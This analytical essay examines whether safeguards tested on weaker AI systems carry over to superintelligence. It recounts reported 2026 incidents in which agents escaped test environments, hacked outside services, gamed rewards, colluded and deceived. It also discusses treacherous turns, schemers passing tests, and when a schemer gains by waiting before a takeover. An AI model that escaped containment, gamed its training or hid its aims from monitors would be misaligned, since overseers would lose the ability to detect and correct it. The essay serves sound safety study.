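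The weaker-stages reply depends more on overall capability than on loss, because a safeguard has to withstand the finished system. So the loss record by itself is weak evidence that takeoff has begun or will be fast. But it does show that an important part of progress can stand still for three years and then improve several times faster within months, which is a problem for anyone who plans safeguards by extending a recent trend.

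### How much of OpenAI's research its agents do

OpenAI's figures on its own research bear more directly on recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that the figure counts how long the agents ran, in eight-hour days, regardless of what they achieved.

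The use of agents was also very uneven. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which concludes that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such counts because research has many other bottlenecks.

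In more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. This is far from research without human help. As a rough calculation, if an agent had a 50% chance of getting through each half-day task without an intervention, and the tasks were independent, it would get through ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. The real chance could be higher, since some researchers probably step in when they don't need to.

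By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that would choose its own questions and need much less supervision. If it meets that date, the automated researcher will arrive about a year and a half after its research intern. This schedule implies a gradual approach to recursive self-improvement, followed by a takeoff whose speed nobody knows, though it is a company's target and not a forecast.

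### Uneven ability

In November OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on where its agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training.

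Yet AI was already far ahead of people in parts of mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So a model could produce new mathematics with almost no steering in the same autumn that OpenAI's agents were failing most of the complex inference tasks its engineers gave them. The comparison isn't exact, because the unreleased model may have been stronger than the agents, but even that model solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems.

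Part of the reason is probably how developers train these systems. Epoch AI notes that the measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A research plan is harder to judge than a proof, which is either valid or not. It may take a year to see whether the plan was good, and two experts may still disagree then.

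AI overtakes people at different times in different skills, so the period when it is "not yet smarter than us" has no single end date. Each safeguard depends on only some of those skills. A lone gatekeeper becomes vulnerable once AI is more persuasive than people, as it already is in text debates. A sealed test environment works only until the AI is good enough at attacking computers to break out. Kahn reports that Pachocki wrote in September that models were already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training after its agents escaped from one such environment. For some kinds of containment, the weaker stages may be over before people agree that AGI has arrived.

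People still seem to be better than AI at choosing research directions, the skill that matters most for how long takeoff lasts. As long as people have to do some of the work, they limit the speed of the whole project. If AI does 90% of a research project in no time and people do the other 10% at their usual pace, the project goes ten times faster. At 99%, it goes a hundred times faster. Uneven ability could therefore prolong the early stages for years and still allow a sudden change at the end, because automating the last few human steps speeds up research much more than automating the first few.

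## OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026

The weaker-stages reply depends on an AI misbehaving while it is still weak enough for people to notice and respond. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents that were far from superintelligent got out of their test environments and the company stopped part of its training to deal with the problem.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

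In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents in its training runs and security tests had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

People at OpenAI were slow to notice what the agents were doing. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts, an internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. The security team fixed the faults it had found and the company restarted its tests, but by July 8 the agents had got out again. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring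 raised the alarm.

On July 20 OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents. It shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while other research continued. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

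On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest risk rating in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

On September 20 an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff had to end the run by hand, about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. Condon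 (2026), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the second halt in three months. OpenAI told the agency that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026), but it had done poorly in alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of its tasks (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

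### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's September post on research acceleration also shows how the August restrictions affected its use of computing power. OpenAI reports that in the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall.

We can work out how the total was divided from these three figures. If the 17.2% rise equals 85% of the 59.2% fall in absolute terms, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as much computing as the Astra class. The table sets the total before the restrictions at 100.

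| Computing allocated to | Before August 7 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| All models | 100 | 97.7 |

Computing for the restricted class fell by more than half, while the total fell by only about 2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summarizes this as "The compute moved rather than stopped". OpenAI draws much the same conclusion and suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to computing power that new controls free up.

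Pausing work on one model delays it, but researchers can keep testing ideas on others and use the results when the restricted work resumes. The capability gap may then widen faster after the pause than it would have before. A two-week pause on one class of models therefore provides less than two weeks of extra time, and how much less depends on how well the findings transfer.

The August restrictions, however, were meant to let OpenAI run Astra in safer conditions, and moving researchers to weaker models in the meantime doesn't defeat that purpose. It is arguably a small version of what the weaker-stages reply recommends. The July shutdown had a wider effect because it affected a service that many projects shared, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. These figures come from a few weeks at one company, but they suggest that a pause meant to slow progress has to cover computing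 power or the research as a whole.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of the computing for the work itself. A rival that skips the monitoring can use the other 17% too, so Vinge's argument about competition applies, though perhaps not very strongly. OpenAI has so far accepted this loss, but it extended the monitoring to all training and tests with tools on its more capable models only after the July incident.

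### Lessons and patches

OpenAI's July 5 repair closed specific holes, but the agents found others within days because they still had the same reasons to look for them. A lasting fix would have to address those reasons.

OpenAI's investigation found that the agents cheated to get higher rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, and adopted one another's goals. The evidence is clearest on the tasks that seemed impossible. One security test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

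Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found one training run may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Agents in that run tried more and more often to get around the limits of their environment, and some of these attempts earned rewards.

OpenAI had met a milder form of the problem elsewhere. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored access under monitoring. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, pointed to the training, since a model that learns never to give up may treat the limits of its test environment as another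 obstacle. This smaller case illustrates the weaker-stages reply better than the larger one does, because people caught the problem during a limited trial and used it to improve their tests.

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its training as well as its security. To address causes that the investigation found, it now rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. By the end of September, there was little sign that these changes had worked. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed OpenAI's own tests. Both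 models may have been too far along in development to benefit much from the new training, so these results are only weak evidence that the training doesn't work.

The July failure happened partly because OpenAI had not applied many of its public products' safeguards to its internal tests. When it later ran the security test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. It also estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI apparently had safeguards that worked fairly well on models at this level but did not use them in the internal tests, where it needed them most.

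September's escape tested the new monitoring. The alert came after 15 minutes, whereas in the spring and summer 54 days had passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion. The response was less impressive. OpenAI's August rules told staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert unless they could show that it was false. If the September alert was of that kind, the run continued after it for about five times as long as the rules allowed.

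### Outside criticism

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The web version from Redwood Research describes the investigation as an excellent precedent for independent inquiries and gives the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face as about 700. Six days is a short time to study that many agents, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access.

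Others thought OpenAI's own report was too shallow. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI understands it has a problem but thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic", and that the technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted what the company had still not disclosed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives.

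Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that developers cannot rely on testing an AI and withholding it if it is dangerous. Testing an agent means running it on a computer, and in July agents did their damage during training and tests. Bilge adds that tests can show that an AI has a dangerous ability but cannot show that it lacks one. So studying AI at the weaker stages, as the reply proposes, carries some of the risk that the study is meant to prevent, and the security of the test environment matters before anyone knows the result.

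The investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning, in which many of the agents had described their intentions openly, something a scheming AI might not do. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI told the technology news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and TNW's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), now opens with that denial. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report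 to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, but they disagree about whether a team spread out in this way still exists.

The change came during a run of departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions the exits of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and of the company's head of ethics. TNW points out that the old structure made a named team responsible for saying when a model had become too dangerous. It also gives the case for the new structure, in which specialists work beside the engineers and may see problems sooner, whereas people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them.

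The events of the summer could support either side of the debate over a central team. In late May, people close to the models saw the warning signs, but the warning did not reach those who needed it, which is an argument for a central team. However, the Preparedness team still existed in May, and the reorganisation evidently did not stop OpenAI from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed its tests.

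### The doomed rock climber

OpenAI used its new safeguards to go on building more capable models. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that safety measures do harm because they let development continue in this way. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who knew this would be wrong to give her the chalk.

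The version of the argument for AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

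The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. If the argument is sound, safeguards on early-stage AGI only help people avoid small disasters on the way to a large one, and the weaker-stages reply is harmful advice. Cappelen and colleagues find the argument surprisingly hard to answer, but they present it as a philosophical puzzle with an implausible conclusion and ask people who work on AI safety which premise they reject.

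A simple calculation shows how demanding it is. Suppose that without safeguards an early failure is certain and does damage E, while with safeguards there is a probability p of a later failure that does damage L. Counting only those failures, the safeguards reduce the expected damage if

p × L < E

Safeguards that only delay a failure make things worse if the later failure would be more severe. If it would be 100 times as bad, the safeguards have to bring its probability below 1%.

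### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 88% after 20 years and keeps rising toward certainty. But if the annual chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%.

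Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve like this for long. All safeguards depend at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable they can become, and each further gain in reliability is harder than the last. Powerful AI could help with safety, but even if its ability to protect kept up on average with its ability to harm, a brief lapse might be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that people could keep an ever more powerful AI safe forever, but they don't make failure certain if people stop increasing its power. Cappelen and colleagues mention a decision not to build very powerful AI as a reply that others might explore.

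Mitigation means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net under a climber would. It challenges the premise that failures get worse with power. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles, and add that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it and sometimes impossible. But they accept ordinary mitigation, and they concede an important exception, which is that the same measure can increase power and limit damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might fall from higher up and be hurt less.

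Holists object to judging a policy by its first failure. Some hope that people will learn from failures, some hope that the benefits of AI will outweigh its harms, and some think the worst disaster is coming anyway, so we should prevent the smaller ones before it. To illustrate this last view, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that saving the village is right, but reply that an AI catastrophe is not certain in the way these attacks are, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

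The village example weakens Cappelen and colleagues' argument more than they acknowledge. They classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but someone who saves the village accepts that the first attack will be bigger. The example instead undermines the "getting worse" premise, because it shows that a world with a worse first failure can be better overall. To defend that premise, they need to show that early failures prevent later ones often enough to make up for the harm the early ones cause.

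### How the events of 2026 bear on the premises

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Nothing that OpenAI's agents did in 2026 came close, so the case gives no direct evidence that such a failure is certain. It does illustrate their point about fallible people and devices, since a warning did not reach the right people in May and an automatic shutdown did not work in September.

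The case is weak evidence against the claim that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful. The September escape did less harm than the July attack, apparently in part because monitoring caught it much sooner. Cappelen and colleagues would not dispute that mitigation worked here, at a weaker stage of AI.

The pause supports the comparison premise most. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Under that policy, safeguards allow the company to build the next model, as chalk allows the climber to go higher. OpenAI also plans to base future models on the same underlying model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

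But the argument also assumes that leaving out safeguards would keep companies from building more powerful AI. OpenAI had a small failure in July and released a more powerful model less than two months later. If small failures don't stop development, leaving out safeguards would cause more of them without preventing a large one. A disaster that killed thousands might change this, but the case doesn't show how governments or companies would react to one.

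The four premises also treat all safety measures alike. Stronger isolation lets a developer continue, while an alignment test can give it a reason to stop. Tests like those that held back GPT-6.1 Astra help only if the developer acts on the results, and here OpenAI was both the tester and the developer. Jackson objects to this arrangement because a company that gives up a release loses customers to its rivals. Jackson would prefer governments to decide which models are safe enough to release.

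## Yudkowsky and Soares on the first critical try

OpenAI could improve its monitoring after July 2026 because its agents had done only limited damage. If an AI killed or permanently overpowered everyone, nobody could make improvements afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, built much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this difference. If they are right, the reply from weaker early stages fails because results from weaker systems won't carry over to the first system able to kill or overpower everyone.

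Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will have to align a superintelligence on the "first critical try". He compared the problem to the history of neural networks, which most researchers built for decades with a fragile function called a sigmoid before finding that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), works better. He expects the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence to use similarly fragile methods, because nobody will have had decades of trial and error to find sturdier ones.

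### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, which they call Before and After. In Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In After, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried. Researchers have to test their methods in Before, but the methods have to work in After.

The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, asks readers to imagine they are considering making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of their country. They could first try him out as the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) make the same point about giving someone power in a board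 game.

The argument has these steps:

1. People can safely test an alignment method only on AIs that could not take over.
2. An AI that could take over is in a different situation. It has an option that earlier AIs lacked, it can see that option, and its mind has probably changed on the way to superintelligence.
3. No test can remove this difference, because a fully realistic test would have to give the AI a real chance to take over.
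4. People can therefore predict the stronger AI's behaviour only by relying on a theory of how AI minds work, and they cannot check that theory beforehand in the conditions that matter.
5. Theories of complicated systems often fail the first time anyone applies them in very different conditions, and people understand AI unusually poorly.
6. If the theory fails, nobody gets to correct it.
7. Therefore a method that has passed every test on weaker AIs will probably fail on the first AI able to take over, and the failure will be permanent.

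None of these steps depends on the speed of takeoff. A slow takeoff might let people test fifty generations of AI instead of five, but all fifty would be too weak to take over. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment under Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025): "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

The supplement also considers some ways around the third premise. Developers might trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, then train it not to try. But the method would then have worked only on an AI gullible enough to believe them. Developers might instead read the AI's internal activity to predict what it would do with real power, but they would need an untested theory to connect what they saw in the laboratory with the real case. They might also set several superintelligences to police one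 another, but that too would have to work the first time.

### The treacherous turn

The change in situation matters because AIs might behave differently once they have power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described one way this could happen, which he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad aims behaves well while it is weak, because developers would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it acts on its real aims. Bensinger and colleagues point out that lying low until an opportunity comes is such an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it.

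Bostrom also thought experience could mislead people about this danger. Self-driving cars crash less as they get smarter, and after many such cases people may conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion would be correct for years and then become badly wrong.

A treacherous turn doesn't always require deception. Suppose developers give an AI the aim of making its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, the best way to do this is to produce useful work. Once it is more capable, it might find that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. This AI never hid anything, so even a perfect lie detector would have detected nothing wrong at the weaker stages. Catching schemers early would therefore not prevent every treacherous turn.

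### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that before any testing, developers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming. An aligned AI passes their safety test 95% of the time, since it sometimes makes honest mistakes. If a scheming AI also passes 95% of the time, the chance that an AI which passes is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20%

The developers have learned nothing about scheming, and that would still be true if the AI passed a hundred more times. The table shows what happens when a scheming AI passes more or less often.

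| Scheming AI passes | Chance of scheming after one pass | After five passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 12% | 1% | 71% |
| 80% of the time | 17% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% of the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% of the time | 21% | 24% | 5% |

In the bottom row, a pass makes it slightly more likely that the AI is scheming, because the schemer is more careful than an honest AI. The figures for five passes assume that the tests are independent. If one trick would beat all five tests, five passes are little more evidence than one.

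Nobody knows how often a real scheming AI would pass the test. The pass rate presumably rises with capability, so the test might be very informative about early-stage AGI and useless for a superintelligence. This supports the reply from weaker early stages only if what people learn while the test still works remains true later.

Developers can also ruin a good test by training on it. Suppose they have 100 models, 20 of which are scheming, and a scheming model passes half the time. The developers keep testing the models and retrain every schemer that fails. Half of these become aligned and the other half learn to pass every time. Eventually only 10 schemers are left, but the test can't detect any of the remaining 10. Bensinger and colleagues similarly warn that training against dangerous thoughts may drive them "underground".

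### Models that reason about their own training

An AI can make a deliberate treacherous turn only if it understands that its behaviour affects what its developers do with it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found signs of this understanding in a Chinese model. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models, for example that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

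GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, ordinary training has produced, as a by-product, an ability that the treacherous turn requires, in an AI far short of superintelligence. But people could read the model's reasoning, so they now have an early example to study. An AI that was better at hiding might leave no such evidence.

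This kind of reasoning could undermine training even when it protects a good goal. For example, a model might believe one answer is right but give the answer it expects its trainers to reward, so that training doesn't remove its honesty.

Honesty is a good goal for a model to keep, but the training process would have rewarded this model for an answer it did not believe. Such training cannot reliably correct a model's goals, whether they are good or bad. The model's written reasoning might not reveal the problem either. If the model wrote that it was dismissing the idea and then gave the expected answer anyway, a monitor might rule out a problem too soon.

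### Models that notice tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more extensive evidence from an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. On July 28, 2026, it discovered that AI agents with open internet access had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 10 such runs out of 122 and says staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes unsanctioned actions to its Mythos 5 model in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

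In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case in a simulation. They kept adding evidence that the model's target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a note telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

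Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often to trust the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

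If the cause is better training, alignment is improving as models become more capable, as supporters of the weaker-stages reply hope. But if the cause is awareness of the test, the newer models may only have become more likely to pass, as in the lower rows of the table. Both could have contributed, and the behaviour alone doesn't show how much each did.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. In July it attacked real people with this justification. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, rather than dismiss it as harmless, even when a model says it is in a simulation. OpenAI has also found that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly which behaviour will earn a reward.

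Mythos 5's answers lend some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. The model showed good judgement when asked direct questions but not during a long, difficult task, though it had no chance of taking over the world in either case. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for such lapses, which is that a model may know what an action would lead to but give that knowledge little weight after a long effort to get past an obstacle. Developers may be able to correct that with better training. The incident also suggests that today's models cannot reliably tell real people from simulated ones, so realistic tests of these models can still be informative.

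### The argument from many small steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous process as if it had only two states. Barak's version of the Bob story has many generations of Bobs. Early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one becomes mayor of a real town. To turn on everyone at the end, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this highly unlikely and expects a series of increasingly large failures instead.

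A rough calculation supports Barak's view. If each generation of scheming AI had a 30% chance of giving itself away, the chance that all ten generations would stay hidden would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Barak admits that people might explain the failures away. In that case they would have missed many chances, which is a different problem from having only one.

Barak also argues that people will become more capable as AI does, since they will use AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it. AIs with different levels of capability will exist at the same time, and those that developers have already tested may help monitor the newest. MIRI is again pessimistic in the separate dispute over how much weaker AI could help with alignment research.

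The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement answers the appeal to accumulated experience with an example from physics. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for delivering a package to another star at close to the speed of light, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have many successful predictions and a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would wrongly feel ready, because Newton's mechanics is inaccurate near the speed of light.

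Yet Newton's error grows smoothly with speed. At 17 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, an object's true momentum exceeds Newton's figure by less than a millionth of one percent. The difference is 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and 15% at half the speed of light. Scientists who could send faster and faster probes would see the theory's errors growing long before they had to make the delivery. The physics example therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if there is a large jump at the end, and Barak denies that there will be one.

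However, the comparison with Mercury's orbit doesn't cover errors that are deliberately hidden. If the errors in alignment include scheming, an AI could look better aligned as the problem gets worse. Small steps are a good answer to errors that grow visibly, but a much weaker answer to an AI that is trying to look aligned.

### Schemers that nobody can catch

Another commenter under Barak's post described how this could happen, using two levels of capability. Above level X, schemers can reliably stay hidden. At level Y, AIs can collectively take over. If Y is far above X, people can study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, since an AI that has trouble hiding may differ in important ways from one that doesn't.

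Suppose X comes at the fourth generation and Y at the ninth. People would catch schemers in the first three generations and fix what they could. They would then get several generations of excellent test results, whether or not the fixes had worked. The 3% figure above would not apply, because it holds only if later generations slip up as often as earlier ones. If Y comes before X, the outlook is much better, because AIs would still be giving themselves away when they first became dangerous.

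The commenter still thought that people could probably study AIs that hide their intentions, but that this could go badly. The AIs would try to avoid detection, researchers might be very rushed, and there might be few capable AIs to study.

A schemer might also act too early. Suppose an AI thinks that an attempt to take over would have a 10% chance of success now and a 95% chance later, but that its aims have only a 5% chance of surviving retraining and replacement until then. Waiting would give it about a 5% chance (0.05 × 0.95) of achieving its aims, so it has reason to act now. It would probably fail and give people a warning. If it thought its aims had a 50% chance of surviving in its successors, waiting would raise its chance to about 48%, and it would have reason to wait.

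Barak thinks it unlikely that one generation of models would wait for a later one to act. The evidence from GLM-5.3 makes this a little more plausible, since a model that can influence how its successors turn out has more reason to wait. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves. Neither finding shows that any model is waiting for an opportunity.

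### Insufficient or irrelevant

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn little about it from experiments and failures before then. He thought researchers could study small-scale versions of the failures they fear, much as in other sciences. He thought the greater difficulty was that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build something dangerous.

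Christiano also questioned the comparison of AI training with natural selection, which MIRI uses to argue that trained systems end up with unintended goals. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they ended up with a taste for junk food. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He suggested that if careful and friendly people bred humans for friendliness, the method might not break down until the humans they bred were far more capable than people are today. Bensinger and colleagues accept that machine learning is much less random than evolution, but think that, like evolution, it tends to settle on simple solutions that only approximate what the trainers wanted.

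Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will strongly influence the behaviour of more powerful ones. That would help developers' present work carry over to later models, although a scheming model's good behaviour could also persist without its aims being any better.

The philosopher William MacAskill discussed the same issue with MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the comments on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Bensinger had written that MIRI considers work on today's AI insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that it will be insufficient, even with help from AGI and extra time gained through control measures. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough.

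Both questions are fair, but someone who wants to show that a superintelligence would be safe has to show that the work will be enough, while someone who says that disaster is nearly certain has to show that it won't be. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. MacAskill puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts, and favours many different measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

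The premises support a high risk better than they support a figure above 90%. Theories often fail in new conditions, but that doesn't mean they fail nine times in ten, and space probes have sometimes worked the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends the book to general readers but is much less certain of its main premise. Even so, a 10% chance of losing everything would be an extraordinary risk, so people can reject MIRI's number and still want developers to slow down.

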